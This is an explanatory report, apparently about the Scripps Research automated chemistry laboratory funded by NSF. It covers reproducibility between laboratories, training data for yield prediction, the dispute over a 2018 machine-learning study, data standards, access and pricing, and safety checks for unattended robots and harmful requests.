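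A robot can repeat its own result even when another laboratory can't reproduce it. Suppose the node runs a palladium reaction three times with powdered potassium carbonate as the base and gets yields of 79%, 80% and 82%. A laboratory in Raleigh follows the same recipe and gets 50%, because its potassium carbonate has coarser grains and dissolves more slowly. The recipe specified the base but not the grain size. Once both laboratories sieve the powder to the same grain size, the Raleigh laboratory gets 80% too.

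A chemist then runs the reaction in a flask with 1,000 times the volume and gets 55%, because the stirrer leaves some of the powder at the bottom. Better stirring brings the yield back to 80%. Heat can also cause problems at this scale, because a flask of the same shape as the vial but 1,000 times the volume has only 100 times the surface to lose heat through. A model trained on the node's results then predicts a 75% yield for a new starting material, but the real yield is 5% because a nitrogen atom in the new molecule binds to the palladium and blocks the catalyst.

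More runs on the robot in La Jolla wouldn't have revealed any of these problems. A robot can repeat a failure consistently, as one did at Iktos with the 14 reductive aminations. The new conditions that OpenAI found with Maria usually kept their advantage at a larger scale, but chemists checked only 14 reactions at that scale.

### Comparing two laboratories

Two laboratories can get different results from the same reaction because their measurements are imprecise. In the nickel study from Doyle's group, Souza reports an uncertainty of about 27% of the measured value, even though the chemists had calibrated the detector with similar compounds. A yield of 60% would be uncertain by about 16 percentage points. If those 16 points are a standard deviation and the errors are independent, single runs in La Jolla and Raleigh would typically differ by about 23 points (16 × √2) even if the chemistry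 were identical.

To detect a real difference of 10 points, each laboratory would need about 21 repeats, which would reduce the uncertainty of the difference to 5 points (23 / √21). One 96-vial plate in each laboratory could hold 24 repeats of four reactions. But repeats can't remove a calibration error that affects the whole plate, so the laboratories should also exchange some finished samples. If both instruments give the same reading for the same sample, any remaining gap in yield comes from the reactions or from how each laboratory prepared its samples.

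The Scripps and NC State announcements include no plan for such a comparison. The comparison would fit the programme well, because NSF expects nodes to propose pilot tests of the reliability and reproducibility of automated methods.

### Why published reactions make poor training data

Chemists have published millions of reactions but rarely publish failures, which a model needs alongside successes to learn what stops a reaction. *Predicting Reaction Yields via Supervised Learning* (Żurański, Martinez Alvarado and colleagues, 2021), a review from Doyle's group, describes published data as often incomplete, inconsistently reported and biased towards positive results. In one large set of reactions that the group ran itself, about 30% gave no product.

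Published procedures also omit details. An author may write "stirred overnight at room temperature" and leave out the stirring speed, the grain size of the base and the age of the catalyst. *When Yield Prediction Does Not Yield Prediction* (Voinarovska, Kabeshov and colleagues, 2024) lists variables that affect the outcome, from the catalyst to the purification. If authors leave out a variable that affected the yield, two reactions with different yields can have identical records, and no model can predict both yields from the records.

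Even the word "yield" has several meanings. Suppose a reaction makes 80 milligrams of product out of a possible 100. One chemist loses 15 milligrams while purifying it and reports 65%. Another measures the product in the unpurified mixture and reports 80%. A third reports the product's share of the ultraviolet signal, which is 95% because leftover starting material hardly absorbs ultraviolet light. A database that stores only the number will contain three different yields for the same reaction.

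Models do much worse on such data. *The challenge of balancing model sensitivity and robustness in predicting yields* (2023) tested 14 combinations of models and molecular descriptions on amide couplings, a common way of linking molecules in drug chemistry, collected from the literature. The best combination was off by 13.5 percentage points on average, compared with 18.5 for guessing the mean yield of 64% every time. Its R² was 0.38, while models often exceed 0.9 on reactions from a single set of plates. Poor records explain only part of the gap, because published reactions also involve a much wider variety of molecules.

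### What a complete record contains

Żurański and colleagues were also working with MIT, Google, Merck and Pfizer on a remedy, the Open Reaction Database (ORD). It gives chemists a free, common, machine-readable format for describing reactions. The table uses invented values to show how the format could describe one vial of the ethyl acetate reaction.

| Part of the record | What it holds | Example |
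|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each substance's identity, amount and role, and how the chemist added it | Acetic acid, 60 mg, reactant; ethanol, 138 mg, reactant; sulfuric acid, 2 mg, catalyst, added last |
| Setup | Vessel, surroundings and any robot | Capped 2 ml glass vial, in air, on a Big Kahuna |
| Conditions | Temperature, pressure, stirring and, where relevant, light or electric current | 60 °C, normal pressure, magnetic stirring at 500 turns a minute |
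| Notes and observations | Safety remarks and anything unusual | Clear liquid throughout |
| Workup | Steps between the reaction and the analysis | Cooled to 20 °C and diluted 100-fold |
| Outcomes | Reaction time, products, yields, method of measurement and raw data | After 4 hours, 88% ethyl acetate by gas chromatography, with a calibration curve and the original data file |
| Provenance | Who ran the reaction, where and when, and any related publication | Operator's name, La Jolla, date and time |

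Software needs unambiguous names for molecules, so a record can identify each one by a line of text called a SMILES string. For example, ethanol is CCO, which stands for two carbon atoms followed by an oxygen atom, with the hydrogen atoms left out. The record also includes units for amounts and temperatures, so a program won't read milligrams as micrograms.

A failed reaction is recorded in the same format, with a yield of zero, and a robot can save it without extra work. But a chemist can leave many of the fields blank and still submit a valid record. The grain size that caused the trouble in Raleigh would probably have to go into a free-text comment, where software could easily miss it. The Chemistry Node will need its own, longer list of required details.

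### The dispute over a 2018 prediction study

A model can be trained on complete, uniform records and still learn little chemistry. Chemists argued about this after Doyle, then at Princeton, and Spencer Dreher of the drug company Merck published *Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning* (Ahneman, Estrada and colleagues, 2018), a study that is now a standard test for yield prediction. It examined the Buchwald–Hartwig amination, a palladium reaction that joins nitrogen to a ring of carbon atoms. Drug chemists use the reaction often, but it works poorly with molecules that contain an isoxazole, a five-membered ring with neighbouring nitrogen and oxygen atoms.

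To measure yields from many different isoxazole-containing molecules, the team would have needed a pure sample of every product. As a shortcut, they added separate isoxazoles to simpler reactions to see which ones interfered. They tested every combination of 15 starting materials, four ligands, three bases and 23 isoxazoles, 4,140 in all. Controls brought the total to 4,608 tiny reactions on three plates. Merck's equipment could run about 1,500 a day, according to Chemistry World's *5000 nanoscale experiments teach algorithm how to predict outcomes of reactions*.

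The team described each reaction with 120 computed properties and trained a *random forest* on 70% of the reactions, chosen at random. This type of model averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts reactions with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a charge is above a certain value. On the other 30% of the reactions, the model's root-mean-square error, a typical error that gives extra weight to large misses, was 7.8 percentage points, and its R² was 0.92. Guessing the average yield every time would have given an error of about 28 points.

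In a harder test, the team trained the model on reactions with 15 of the isoxazoles and used it to predict yields for reactions with the other eight. The error rose to 11.3 points and R² fell to 0.83, which still looked impressive for additives that were not in the training data.

Kangway Chuang and Michael Keiser of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) noticed errors in the article soon after it appeared online. They helped the Princeton group fix minor bugs in its code, according to UCSF's *Training computers to think more like scientists* (2019), and the group published a correction. As a control, Chuang then replaced the chemical properties with random numbers and trained the same kind of model again, and its predictions were almost as good.

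Random numbers can work because they identify each molecule. Each isoxazole appeared in about 180 reactions, so a random 70% split put about 126 of those reactions in the training data. Every molecule in the test data therefore also appeared many times in the training data, and only the combinations were new. Suppose the average yield is 50%, reactions with ligand A average 60% and reactions with isoxazole X average 30%. A model can add the two effects and predict 40% for A with X (50 + 10 − 20) without any information about what A and X are made of.

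Chuang and Keiser argued in their *Comment on "Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling using machine learning"* that the study's design couldn't distinguish models that used chemistry from models that used random numbers. They applied this criticism to both the random split and the predictions for new additives. Keiser allowed that chemical properties might well matter but said the study had failed to prove it.

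The Princeton group disagreed about the new additives. In *Response to Comment on “Predicting reaction performance in C–N cross-coupling”*, Estrada, Ahneman and colleagues reported that the model with chemical properties significantly outperformed the random versions on molecules outside the training data. Estrada told Chemistry World that a fair test had to include additives with extreme effects. A model can ignore a new isoxazole with an average effect and still predict well, but if the isoxazole stops the reaction completely, a model that has only a random label for it has no way to predict that.

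In a later, stricter test, Żurański and colleagues in Doyle's group removed one isoxazole at a time, trained models on the other 21 and predicted the yields of the 180 reactions they had left out. They compared seven kinds of model with two baselines, a random forest given random numbers instead of chemical properties and a simple average of the same reaction's yields with the other isoxazoles. Only the random forest given chemical properties beat both. It improved on the random-number version by 2–6%, which the group considered too little to make the model more useful for prediction. The error ranged from 5% to 25% depending on the isoxazole.

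The group also tested 740 reactions that replace an alcohol's hydroxyl group with fluorine. None of the models did significantly better than the simple average on alcohols they hadn't seen.

Chuang and Keiser were therefore right that the 0.92 was weak evidence of chemical learning, but chemical properties did help slightly with new isoxazoles, as the Princeton group had claimed. The most informative properties described one carbon atom in the isoxazole ring, which suggested how some isoxazoles might turn into a catalyst poison. The chemists tested a compound that this change would produce, and it severely inhibited the reaction.

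### Predicting unseen molecules since then

Żurański and colleagues urged chemists to test models on molecules left out of the training data, but many still use random splits. Mirji, Madiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Aware Morgan Fingerprints for Reaction Yield Prediction*, report an R² of 0.969 on the 2018 reactions, averaged over ten random splits. They caution that such models learn which patterns accompany high yields, not what causes them, and can fail without warning on different chemistry. *RxnPFN* (2026), from November, also uses ten random splits to compare models on this reaction.

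The harder test is becoming more common. *Uni-Mol3* (2025) describes a model first trained on a large collection of other reactions, then tested on four groups of isoxazoles missing from its yield data. The model had the best score on 11 of 12 measures. This suggests that broad training may help with new molecules, although only the isoxazoles were new in these reactions. *RxnCLF* (2026) points out that public datasets like this one cover a narrow range of chemistry but have consistent measurements. It suggests that a mixture of reaction types may explain poorer results on a company's private data.

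Language models have the same problem despite knowing more chemistry. *Crucible* (2026) gives an example in which an agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to predict the yield of a Buchwald–Hartwig reaction with an isoxazole added, to within ten percentage points. The agent estimated 80–95% from what it knew of the ligand and base. It considered twice whether the yield might be much lower, but kept its estimate, which was wrong. One question is very weak evidence about language models in general, but it shows how an unfamiliar additive can make good general knowledge misleading.

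Doyle's group has the most useful recent evidence for the node. The nickel reaction that Souza describes joins an aryl bromide, which contains a ring, to an alkyl bromide, which supplies a more flexible carbon group. Doyle's team started with eight aryl bromides and 2,776 alkyl bromides, enough for 22,208 products. For each 96-well plate, the team used the 12 alkyl bromides for which a random forest's predictions were most uncertain. The predictions stopped improving after 250 to 350 products, or 1–2% of the possibilities.

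The model's errors were larger for four new aryl bromides. Testing each of the four with about 20 alkyl bromides and adding the results was enough to reduce the errors sharply. Souza concludes that having some data on at least one of the two starting materials mattered more than the model's ability to generalise. Someone who brings an unfamiliar molecule to the node should therefore expect to use part of a plate to collect such data.

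Even before it had those results, the model could help chemists avoid failures. The group picked reactions for which this model predicted good yields with the new aryl bromides and a model trained on randomly chosen reactions predicted failure. Of these reactions, 80% gave yields above 10%, compared with 36% when the predictions were reversed. In the ordinary test set for those aryl bromides, 23% of yields exceeded 10%. The 80% figure comes from reactions chosen because the models disagreed, so the benefit in everyday use may be smaller.

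Chemists may not need exact yield predictions to choose reaction conditions. *Recommending reaction conditions with label ranking* (2025) describes models that rank four sets of conditions for a new starting material. If a model overestimates all four yields by 20 percentage points, the best conditions still come first. Either way, *Dataset Design for Building Models of Chemical Reactivity* (2023), by Raghavan, Haas and colleagues, including Doyle, suggests that the choice of training data may matter more than anything else. Twenty laboratories could collect far more varied data than one, provided their records are compatible.

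### The programme's data rules

NSF wants the nodes to share data with one another from the start, including experimental results, instrument calibrations, environmental data such as room conditions, and operating data from the machines. Suppose the yield of a standard reaction at Scripps falls from 80% to 60% in one week. A chemist in another laboratory who saw only the yields might think the reaction itself was the problem. The calibration data could show that a detector had drifted, the humidity readings that the catalyst may have been damp, and the robot's log that it had paused halfway through dispensing.

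Every workflow must also generate a detailed report of its methods, quality control and data analysis. NSF wants these reports to be auditable, so an outsider should be able to trace a yield back to the original measurement and the steps that led to it. If an agent reads the LC-MS charts, the report should include the agent's version and any result it rejected.

The nodes must follow recognised standards such as Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) or Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). GMP sets rules for making products such as medicines to a consistent quality. GLP covers safety studies that companies submit to regulators, and requires written procedures, maintained instruments, independent quality checks and archived raw data. GLP is the closer model for a laboratory that screens catalysts in small vials. Full GMP would add a lot of cost for little benefit, and NSF's phrase "such as" seems to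 leave room for a lighter standard.

The common standards that NSF requires also cover experimental protocols and metadata. Hammer, Leonov and colleagues warn in *Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* that without a standard connecting chemistry to software and hardware, laboratories may lose data and be unable to reproduce reactions. A single format for all 20 nodes will be difficult because a protein laboratory does not need a field for palladium ligands. The nodes could all agree on units, times, instruments and calibrations, and those that run similar reactions, such as Scripps and NC State, could agree on the chemical details.

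### Making human protocols usable by machines

Stanford's node leads the work on shared standards for giving instructions to the laboratories, through a project called GEMSTONE ("generalizable experimental methods and standards for transparent, open, networked execution"). Hadhazy (2026), in *Stanford Medicine researchers awarded $20 million for AI-guided research facilities*, reports that Musen's team will do this work for all 20 groups. Its partners are Purdue University, Morehouse College and Emerald Cloud Lab.

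The team plans to use software to translate protocols written in ordinary language into procedures that a cloud laboratory can run. Musen gives the example of "stir thoroughly", which a person can interpret by looking at the flask but a robot can't follow without numbers. PNNL's AutoLabs already does a similar translation for the Big Kahuna. GEMSTONE is meant to develop a common language for many laboratories with different machines, which is harder.

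Numerical settings won't always be enough to reproduce a step in another laboratory. A translator might turn "stir thoroughly" into 500 turns a minute for ten minutes, but the same speed mixes a narrow vial and a wide flask differently. A portable protocol would also need to include the purpose of the step, such as keeping all the powder suspended, and a way to check the result, such as a camera image. Each laboratory could then choose its own speed. In the Raleigh example, this would help with the stirring but not with the grain size, which the original chemist would still have to record.

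### Publishing the data

NSF's early-sharing rule applies to data exchanged among the nodes, not to publication. The Astera Institute, the programme's philanthropic partner, focuses on public sharing. NSF says Astera will support common standards for metadata, data and AI, platforms for sharing data, and new ways to publish results.

Moss describes laboratories publishing data as they produce it instead of waiting for a journal article. Astera is building a platform called The Stacks to experiment with this. Continuous publication would suit a robotic laboratory, because a plate with 90 failed reactions rarely leads to an article but may be valuable training data. However, an error such as a misread peak could enter other people's models before a chemist noticed it, so each record would need a version number and a visible correction if the yield changed.

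Moss also argues that automated experiments in controlled environments, with good metadata, are inherently more reproducible. That is likely for repeats on the same robot, but another laboratory's success depends on whether the metadata include the details that affect the result.

NSF says Astera will work with "selected teams", but Scripps's announcement doesn't say that Scripps is one of them. The node could still publish its reactions, including the failed ones, without Astera's help by depositing them in the Open Reaction Database (ORD).

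## Open access: who can use the laboratory and who pays

Scripps Research calls the laboratory "open-access". In publishing, the term means that anyone can read an article for free, but a laboratory can be open in several ways and may offer one without the others. Even if the Chemistry Node publishes every result, for example, a chemist whose reaction isn't among them will still need time on the robots. The table compares these kinds of openness with NSF's terms and with the announcement that UCLA reprints.

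| What might be open | What that would mean | What NSF or Scripps has promised | What they have left unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments | Researchers outside the project can run experiments | The node must be ready for outside users after two years | How much time outsiders will get |
| Interfaces | Users' own programs can control the instruments through published commands | NSF requires open, standardised interfaces | Whether every instrument will have one |
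| Data | Anyone can download the results | The nodes will share data with one another and develop open standards | Which results will become public, and when |
| Software | Anyone can read, change and reuse the code | UCLA will use open-source tools | The licence for Sunthetics's software |
| Price | Users pay nothing | No promise | Any fees, and who will pay for chemicals |

Pulse 2.0 reports that the project emphasises open data standards so that scientists can share findings freely. An open standard makes only the format public, so a company could save its results in that format and keep them on a private server.

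The node could be free to use during the award, because NSF's money can cover most of the cost of a plate of reactions. However, NSF applies a federal regulation, 2 CFR 200.313(c), to any instrument the team buys with the award. Under this rule, award holders should consider charging user fees where appropriate. While the government keeps an interest in the equipment, they also generally can't use it to provide services for less than private companies charge for equivalent ones. Scripps already owned some of the robots before the award, so the node may end up with different pricing rules for old and new machines.

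### "Anywhere in the world"

Orzolek wants the node to serve "a user anywhere in the world" by year four. The announcement that gives this goal also describes the laboratory as "nationally accessible", which is closer to what NSF is paying for. NSF asked for users from across the United States in its call for proposals, and spoke of helping more "U.S. based labs" when it announced the awards. Dailing similarly describes the PoLARIS polymer project as a service for underserved researchers across the nation.

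The two descriptions are compatible if Orzolek is describing what the technology could do. The laboratory's website would work as well from abroad as from within the United States. NSF set no general ban on foreign users, although US law excludes certain listed foreign organisations from programmes of this kind. But the node will have limited time for outsiders, and a team that answers to NSF will probably give most of it to Americans. Foreign chemists would also have to get starting materials through customs. They seem more likely to take part as collaborators of American groups, or as paying customers once the award has ended.

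### How the node will choose its users

NSF expects each node to find new users through recruitment workshops, held mostly in the second year. The node must advertise the workshops, and its staff use them to look for experiments that are interesting, likely to matter and suitable for the machines. A review process then selects users from the attendees. These users must attend an onboarding workshop to learn to operate the node remotely. The node must reserve a share of its instrument time and staff for them in years 3 and 4, but it can admit them earlier if the equipment is fully working.

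NSF left the size of that share to the applicants. If the node runs one plate every working day, or 250 a year, and reserves 20% of them for newcomers, they get 50 plates a year. If each newcomer runs a closed-loop search of five plates, the node can serve ten newcomers a year, or 20 by the end of the award. At four plates a day, it could serve 80 by then. Either number would be a small fraction of the chemists in the country who might want to use it.

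The review criteria will therefore matter a great deal, and Scripps hasn't announced them. NSF wants the node to serve seven kinds of user whose needs conflict. High-throughput users run many variants of one workflow and could keep a robot busy for a month with little help. First-time users may need only one plate but many hours of staff time. "Prototyping" users want to try a workflow before buying the same equipment for their own laboratory. NSF asked each team to propose its own measures of success. Counting reactions would favour high-throughput users, while counting new institutions would favour first-time users.

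### Places for colleges and companies

NSF and Scripps both say the node should reach R2 universities (which do a lot of research, but less than the top tier), colleges that mainly teach undergraduates, and two-year colleges. Few of these institutions could afford a robot like the Big Kahuna or the staff to run it.

NSF expects even first-time users to have demonstrated laboratory experience and a scientific problem of some significance, a description that fits a chemistry professor at a small college better than the professor's students. But NSF also allows the node to use reserved time for undergraduate and graduate courses, so students can get access that way. A class of 24 could share one 96-vial plate, with each student planning four reactions.

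Scripps promises students "hands-on learning", although the robot does the manual work in a remote experiment. A student who logs in from a community college can learn to plan a screen, read the LC-MS charts and decide what to try next, but not to weigh a powder or notice that a solution has turned black. Visits to La Jolla could fill that gap, but the announcement doesn't mention any.

Companies may use the network too. NSF mentions firms that have won awards from SBIR and STTR, two federal programmes that fund research at small businesses, and expects the laboratories to lower costs for start-ups. But a drug company will hesitate to send an unpatented molecule to a laboratory that shares its data with 19 others, and NSF's solicitation contains no specific exception for a paying company's results.

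Patent ownership is a further problem. A UCLA policy for campus services (UCLA (2018)) generally requires a service to be clearly distinguishable from research, and the staff shouldn't need to contribute ideas of their own, such as input on the protocol. This keeps ownership simple, because the customer designs the experiment and the university only runs it. At the Chemistry Node, staff will help design experiments and software will propose the next ones. If one of those proposals leads to a valuable catalyst, the user, Scripps and Sunthetics could all claim some credit, so they will need to agree on ownership before experiments begin.

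### What a remote user still needs

A chemist given time on the robots still has to supply any molecules the node doesn't stock. At 10 micromoles per vial, a 96-vial plate uses 0.96 millimoles of a starting material. If a mole of it weighs 400 grams, that is 384 milligrams, plus whatever the robot loses in its tubing and containers. That much of a simple compound is cheap to buy, but it might be the entire supply of a molecule that took 15 steps to make. The chemist may also need a pure sample of the product to calibrate the yield measurements, and a way to get promising mixtures back for purification.

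Training takes longer than for most laboratory instruments. At UCLA's own high-throughput facility, which has two Unchained Labs robots, training on the hardware and software takes about a week, according to UCLA. A professor with a full teaching load might not have a week to spare. The facility's staff will also set up, run and analyse the whole screen (UCLA), which suits occasional users better.

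### What a day on a similar robot costs

Scripps hasn't announced prices for the node, but the UCLA facility's prices are a good guide. Doyle led the effort to buy that facility's robots, which handle solids and liquids in an oxygen-free box, run 96-vial plates and can operate under pressure. UCLA's price list, *High Throughput Synthesis and Catalysis Facility*, gives the price of the two-robot system as $99 for internal users and either $138 or $298 for external users.

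The list omits the unit of time, which is probably an hour. UCLA's *The Mass Spectrometry Facility* gives a rate of $50 an hour for University of California users who run a mass spectrometer themselves at a sister laboratory in the same instrument centre. The robot facility's internal mass-spectrometry rate is also $50. A rate of $99 a day would be implausibly low for equipment worth over a million dollars.

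The two external rates follow a formula in UCLA's *Overhead Recovery and Markup Revenue*. UCLA starts from the $99 break-even rate and adds 39% for overheads such as administration, which gives $138. A department may then add a mark-up, here $160, to reach the market price. UCLA doesn't specify which outsiders pay the mark-up, but they are most likely companies. UCLA's 2018 policy forbids subsidised rates for external customers but treats other University of California campuses as internal. A chemist at UC San Diego would therefore pay $99 an hour, while one at nearby Scripps would pay at least $138.

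The next table estimates the cost of a one-day screen of 96 reactions, assuming all rates are hourly. The estimate includes eight hours on the robots, four hours of staff time and six hours of LC-MS, which is enough for 96 samples at 3.5 minutes each.

| Item | Internal | External, with overhead | External, with overhead and mark-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots, 8 hours | $792 | $1,104 | $2,384 |
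| Staff, 4 hours | $396 | $552 | $552 |
| LC-MS, 6 hours | $300 | $414 | $1,068 |
| Total | $1,488 | $2,070 | $4,004 |
| Cost per reaction | $15.50 | $21.56 | $41.71 |

With a slower analysis of 15 minutes per sample, the LC-MS would run for 24 hours and cost more than the robots, and the three totals would rise to $2,388, $3,312 and $7,208. With the faster method, a closed-loop search of five plates would cost an outside academic $10,350 and a company that paid the mark-up about $20,000.

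Users may have to pay separately for chemicals. UC Santa Cruz, which runs another robot facility, doesn't include reagents or disposable supplies in its instrument fees and expects users to bring their own gloves and tubes. Buying reagents separately could add hundreds of dollars to the cost of screening expensive palladium catalysts.

UCLA's rates also leave out most of what the robots cost to buy. The university received $1,291,573 for high-throughput equipment, according to NIH's *High-Throughput Synthesis Equipment*, and UCLA's policy excludes equipment bought with research grants from the break-even calculation. If the machines last ten years and run for 2,000 hours a year, the purchase price is $65 an hour. At 500 hours a year, it is $258 an hour, far more than the internal rate, so buying such expensive robots makes economic sense only if enough people use them.

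### Earlier remote laboratories

The drug company Eli Lilly and the automation company Strateos opened a remote-controlled laboratory in San Diego in January 2020 to design, make and test possible medicines. Lilly was its main customer, and the partners planned to admit outside researchers too. A large customer guarantees income from the start, but it also has a strong claim on the machines, and the laboratory can lose most of its income if that customer leaves. The Scripps laboratory will rely on NSF in a similar way for four years.

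Emerald Cloud Lab sells remote experiments commercially, mainly in the life sciences. Its customers write their experiments in the company's own programming language, which gives them precise control but takes time to learn. The company was still active in 2026, as one of Stanford's partners in the GEMSTONE project. This shows that a commercial cloud laboratory can survive, but it is weak evidence that a chemistry facility whose intended users include two-year colleges could do the same.

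Carnegie Mellon University chose Emerald to build a $40 million cloud laboratory on the university's model of shared academic use. They announced it in 2021, but it was still only planned in 2023, when Gomes's group was building Coscientist. The Chemistry Node should avoid most of that delay, since NSF funded only existing facilities. But Carnegie Mellon's AI Science Foundry is now one of the 20 teams that NSF will support, which suggests that a large initial investment doesn't remove the need for operating money.

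PNNL has the clearest pricing rule. Its Environmental Molecular Sciences Laboratory, a national user facility, charges nothing for research that its reviewers have accepted and that the users intend to publish. Companies that want to keep their results private pay the full cost. Scripps could adopt the same rule during the award, but to keep it afterwards it would need a sponsor that funds the laboratory every year, as the US Department of Energy does for PNNL's facility.

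### One shared laboratory or many small ones

Chemists disagree about how far to centralise automation. Participants at a 2024 meeting debated the merits of national versus local and regional facilities, and how to share access fairly (Research Corporation for Science Advancement, 2024).

For large robots, sharing usually costs an academic group less than buying. Spread over ten years, UCLA's $1.29 million of equipment costs about $129,000 a year, excluding repairs and staff. An outside academic would pay $1,104 for robot time per one-day screen, so a group would have to run about 117 screens a year for buying to cost no more than renting. Few academic groups run that many. NIH paid for UCLA's machines, which makes renting look cheaper than it otherwise would, but even at twice the rent, the group would have to run about one screen a week.

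The result reverses for cheap machines such as the RoboChem-Flex, which costs about $5,000 without analytical instruments, or roughly the price of two and a half one-day screens for an outside academic. A group can also redesign the 3D-printed parts for its own chemistry, according to the University of Amsterdam. In theory, $19.5 million would buy 3,900 of these systems, but it would equip only about 95 laboratories if each also needed a $200,000 LC-MS. The robot is therefore most attractive to groups that already have access to an instrument.

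Groups with their own machine also spend less time waiting. If a shared laboratory gives each user one slot a week, a search with five rounds takes five weeks, however fast the robot is. A group with its own machine can start the next round as soon as the results arrive. Shared laboratories could shorten the wait by using software to combine small batches from several users on one plate, provided the reactions can run at the same temperature.

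Peptide synthesis, which links amino acids into short chains, suggests that the two approaches can be used one after the other. Burke, a speaker at a meeting of the National Academies, pointed out that established companies automated it first and that students now do it in ordinary laboratories by typing a sequence into a computer. But the steps of peptide synthesis are all much alike, whereas the node's linked catalytic cycles differ from one reaction to the next. A central laboratory with a large store of catalysts seems the better place to work out such reactions. Once a workflow is reliable, NSF's prototyping users could run it in their own laboratories on cheaper equipment.

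### Who controls the software

Baru and Vadati (2025), in *NSF Test Bed*, compare the programme with early supercomputer centres, where manufacturers such as Cray and IBM stationed technical staff. Sunthetics, which is building the node's web interface, has a similar role in La Jolla. A company can offer maintenance and user support that university groups often struggle to provide after the student who wrote the code graduates.

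The arrangement could also leave the node dependent on one supplier. If Sunthetics raised its price in year 5 or went out of business, Scripps would need another way to send experiments to the robots. NSF's requirement for open interfaces gives some protection. An open interface lets other programs send the same commands without obliging Sunthetics to publish its code. A user might therefore choose reactions with EDBO+ and submit them without using Sunthetics's optimiser.

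That protection works only if the interface covers everything a user needs. If an outside program could start a plate, but only Sunthetics's website could retrieve the LC-MS data or the record of failed vials, users would still depend on the company for the results they need to choose their next experiments. Doyle's group could test the interface by running a complete search, from the first request to the last result, with only open-source software.

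Users will also want to know what happens to their data. According to Pulse 2.0, the platform includes AI models trained on chemical reactivity data, and every reaction at the node could improve such a model. If Sunthetics may train commercial software on users' results, users would be giving the company valuable data even if they paid no fee. Some would accept that in return for free experiments, but a company with an unpatented molecule probably wouldn't. The announcement doesn't cover this, and Scripps should settle it before outside users arrive.

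### Paying for the node after year 4

NSF's key criteria for choosing the teams included their financial plans for the years after federal funding ends. Scripps must have submitted such a plan, but the announcement doesn't describe it.

UCLA's prices give an idea of how many users the node might need. At UCLA, the overhead part of the fee goes to the dean, so the facility keeps $1,488 of the $2,070 an outside academic pays for a screen, and $3,422 of the $4,004 a company pays. If the node kept the same amounts and cost $1 million a year to run after 2030, mostly for staff and maintenance, it would need about 672 academic screens or 292 company screens a year to cover its costs. At eight hours each, the academic screens would occupy the robots for 5,376 hours, including many nights and weekends. The company screens would take 2,336 hours, slightly more than a normal working year.

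The node would therefore be under pressure to favour companies just as the award ended. A professor at a two-year college is unlikely to have $10,350 for a five-plate search, and a free place in year 4 won't help with the next project in year 5. Scripps could use profits from companies to pay for some academic places. Each company screen at the marked-up rate earns $1,934 more than an academic one, which would cover the break-even cost of one free screen and leave about $450. The node could then give away one plate for every plate it sold to a company, but the free plates would contribute almost nothing towards the $1 million.

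Supercomputer centres faced the same problem, and the US government has kept paying for academic computing for decades. Chemistry experiments are harder to provide for free, because each extra plate uses up catalysts, vials and staff time. If Congress or another sponsor doesn't provide operating money after 2030, the laboratory will most likely remain open to applicants from anywhere but charge most of them.

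## Safety and access control

In a laboratory that runs overnight for users its staff have never met, a reaction can cause an accident while nobody is in the room, a user can ask for a harmful substance, and software can send the robots an unsafe or unauthorised instruction. The announcement that UCLA reprints doesn't describe how the Chemistry Node will deal with any of these risks, and Scripps Research doesn't appear to have published a later document that does. NSF asked every applicant for a plan, so Scripps must have written one.

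### Accidents in unattended reactions

Small vials are safer than flasks, but a concentrated reaction can be dangerous even in a small vial. Suppose a vial holds 10 micromoles of starting material in half a millilitre of solvent, and the reaction releases 100 kilojoules per mole. That is one joule of heat, enough to warm the liquid by about 1 °C. At 50 times the concentration, the same vial could warm by about 50 °C, which would boil many solvents and might burst a sealed vial. The node therefore needs limits on concentration and quantity as well as on the heater setting.

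Laboratories back up such limits with *interlocks*, devices that block an action unless a condition is met. One interlock might stop the robot arm when someone opens its enclosure, and another might close the hydrogen valve if the ventilation fails. *Rise of the Robochemist* (2025) points out that enclosures and interlocks reduce people's exposure to dangerous chemicals but can't remove the risk, because people still set up the machines and often have to intervene.

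A controller can also slow a machine down before it reaches a limit. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a proposed safety framework for self-driving laboratories, uses a method called a control barrier function. For a heater with a limit of 100 °C, a simple version is

rate of heating ≤ γ(100 − T)

where T is the current temperature and γ sets how cautious the controller is. If γ is 0.1 per minute, the heater may add 6 °C a minute at 40 °C, 1 °C a minute at 90 °C and nothing at 100 °C. If software asks for 5 °C a minute throughout, the controller allows this at 40 °C and cuts it to 1 °C at 90 °C.

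The guarantee holds only if the controller has enough influence over the temperature. Once a reaction produces heat faster than the vial can lose it, switching off the heater won't stop the reaction. The controller also depends on a working sensor. Reactions under pressure therefore need a mechanical relief valve as well, which opens without software.

Before a run, software can check the ingredients against a table of incompatible chemicals, such as strong oxidants and flammable solvents. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes a simulation that rejects a plan if it combines hazardous reagents, overfills a container or shakes it too fast. A table can miss a mixture that nobody has tested, or one that is dangerous only with a catalyst. Chemists therefore still need to check the plans, as they did in OpenAI's work with Maria.

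According to *PREVENT* (2025), the laser and force sensors on mobile robots don't detect small hazards such as a vial or a puddle on the floor, and a robot may drop a vial without registering it. *Chemist Eye* (2025), from the University of Liverpool, uses cameras and a model that interprets images to watch for fires, accidents and missing protective equipment. Someone or something must still act on its warnings. Waking a graduate student, as the A-Lab does, is reasonable for a jammed rack but too slow for a fire, so the machines should first shut themselves down safely.

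### Users who want a harmful substance

A user with a university email address might ask the node for a compound on a chemical-weapons list and describe the work as a toxicology study. No single check would reliably catch every such request, so a laboratory needs several.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Staff confirm the user's identity, employer and purpose | A genuine chemist who means harm |
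| Product screening | Software compares the requested molecule with lists of chemical weapons and controlled drugs | A harmful molecule that is on no list |
| Quantity limits | The robot refuses to make more than a set amount | Substances that are dangerous in milligrams |
| Human approval | A chemist reviews unusual requests before the run | Hazards outside the chemist's expertise |
| Logs | The laboratory records every request, run and shipment | Harm that occurs before anyone reads the log |

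The Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty, lists chemicals in three schedules, and US drug law has five schedules. Some entries cover families of related molecules, so screening software has to compare structures as well as names.

Screening is harder at a laboratory that looks for new reactions, because a check on the requested product doesn't cover unexpected ones. In a closed loop, software also proposes new experiments after staff have approved the first plate. The node should therefore screen every round, and a chemist should review any unexplained product before the laboratory ships a sample.

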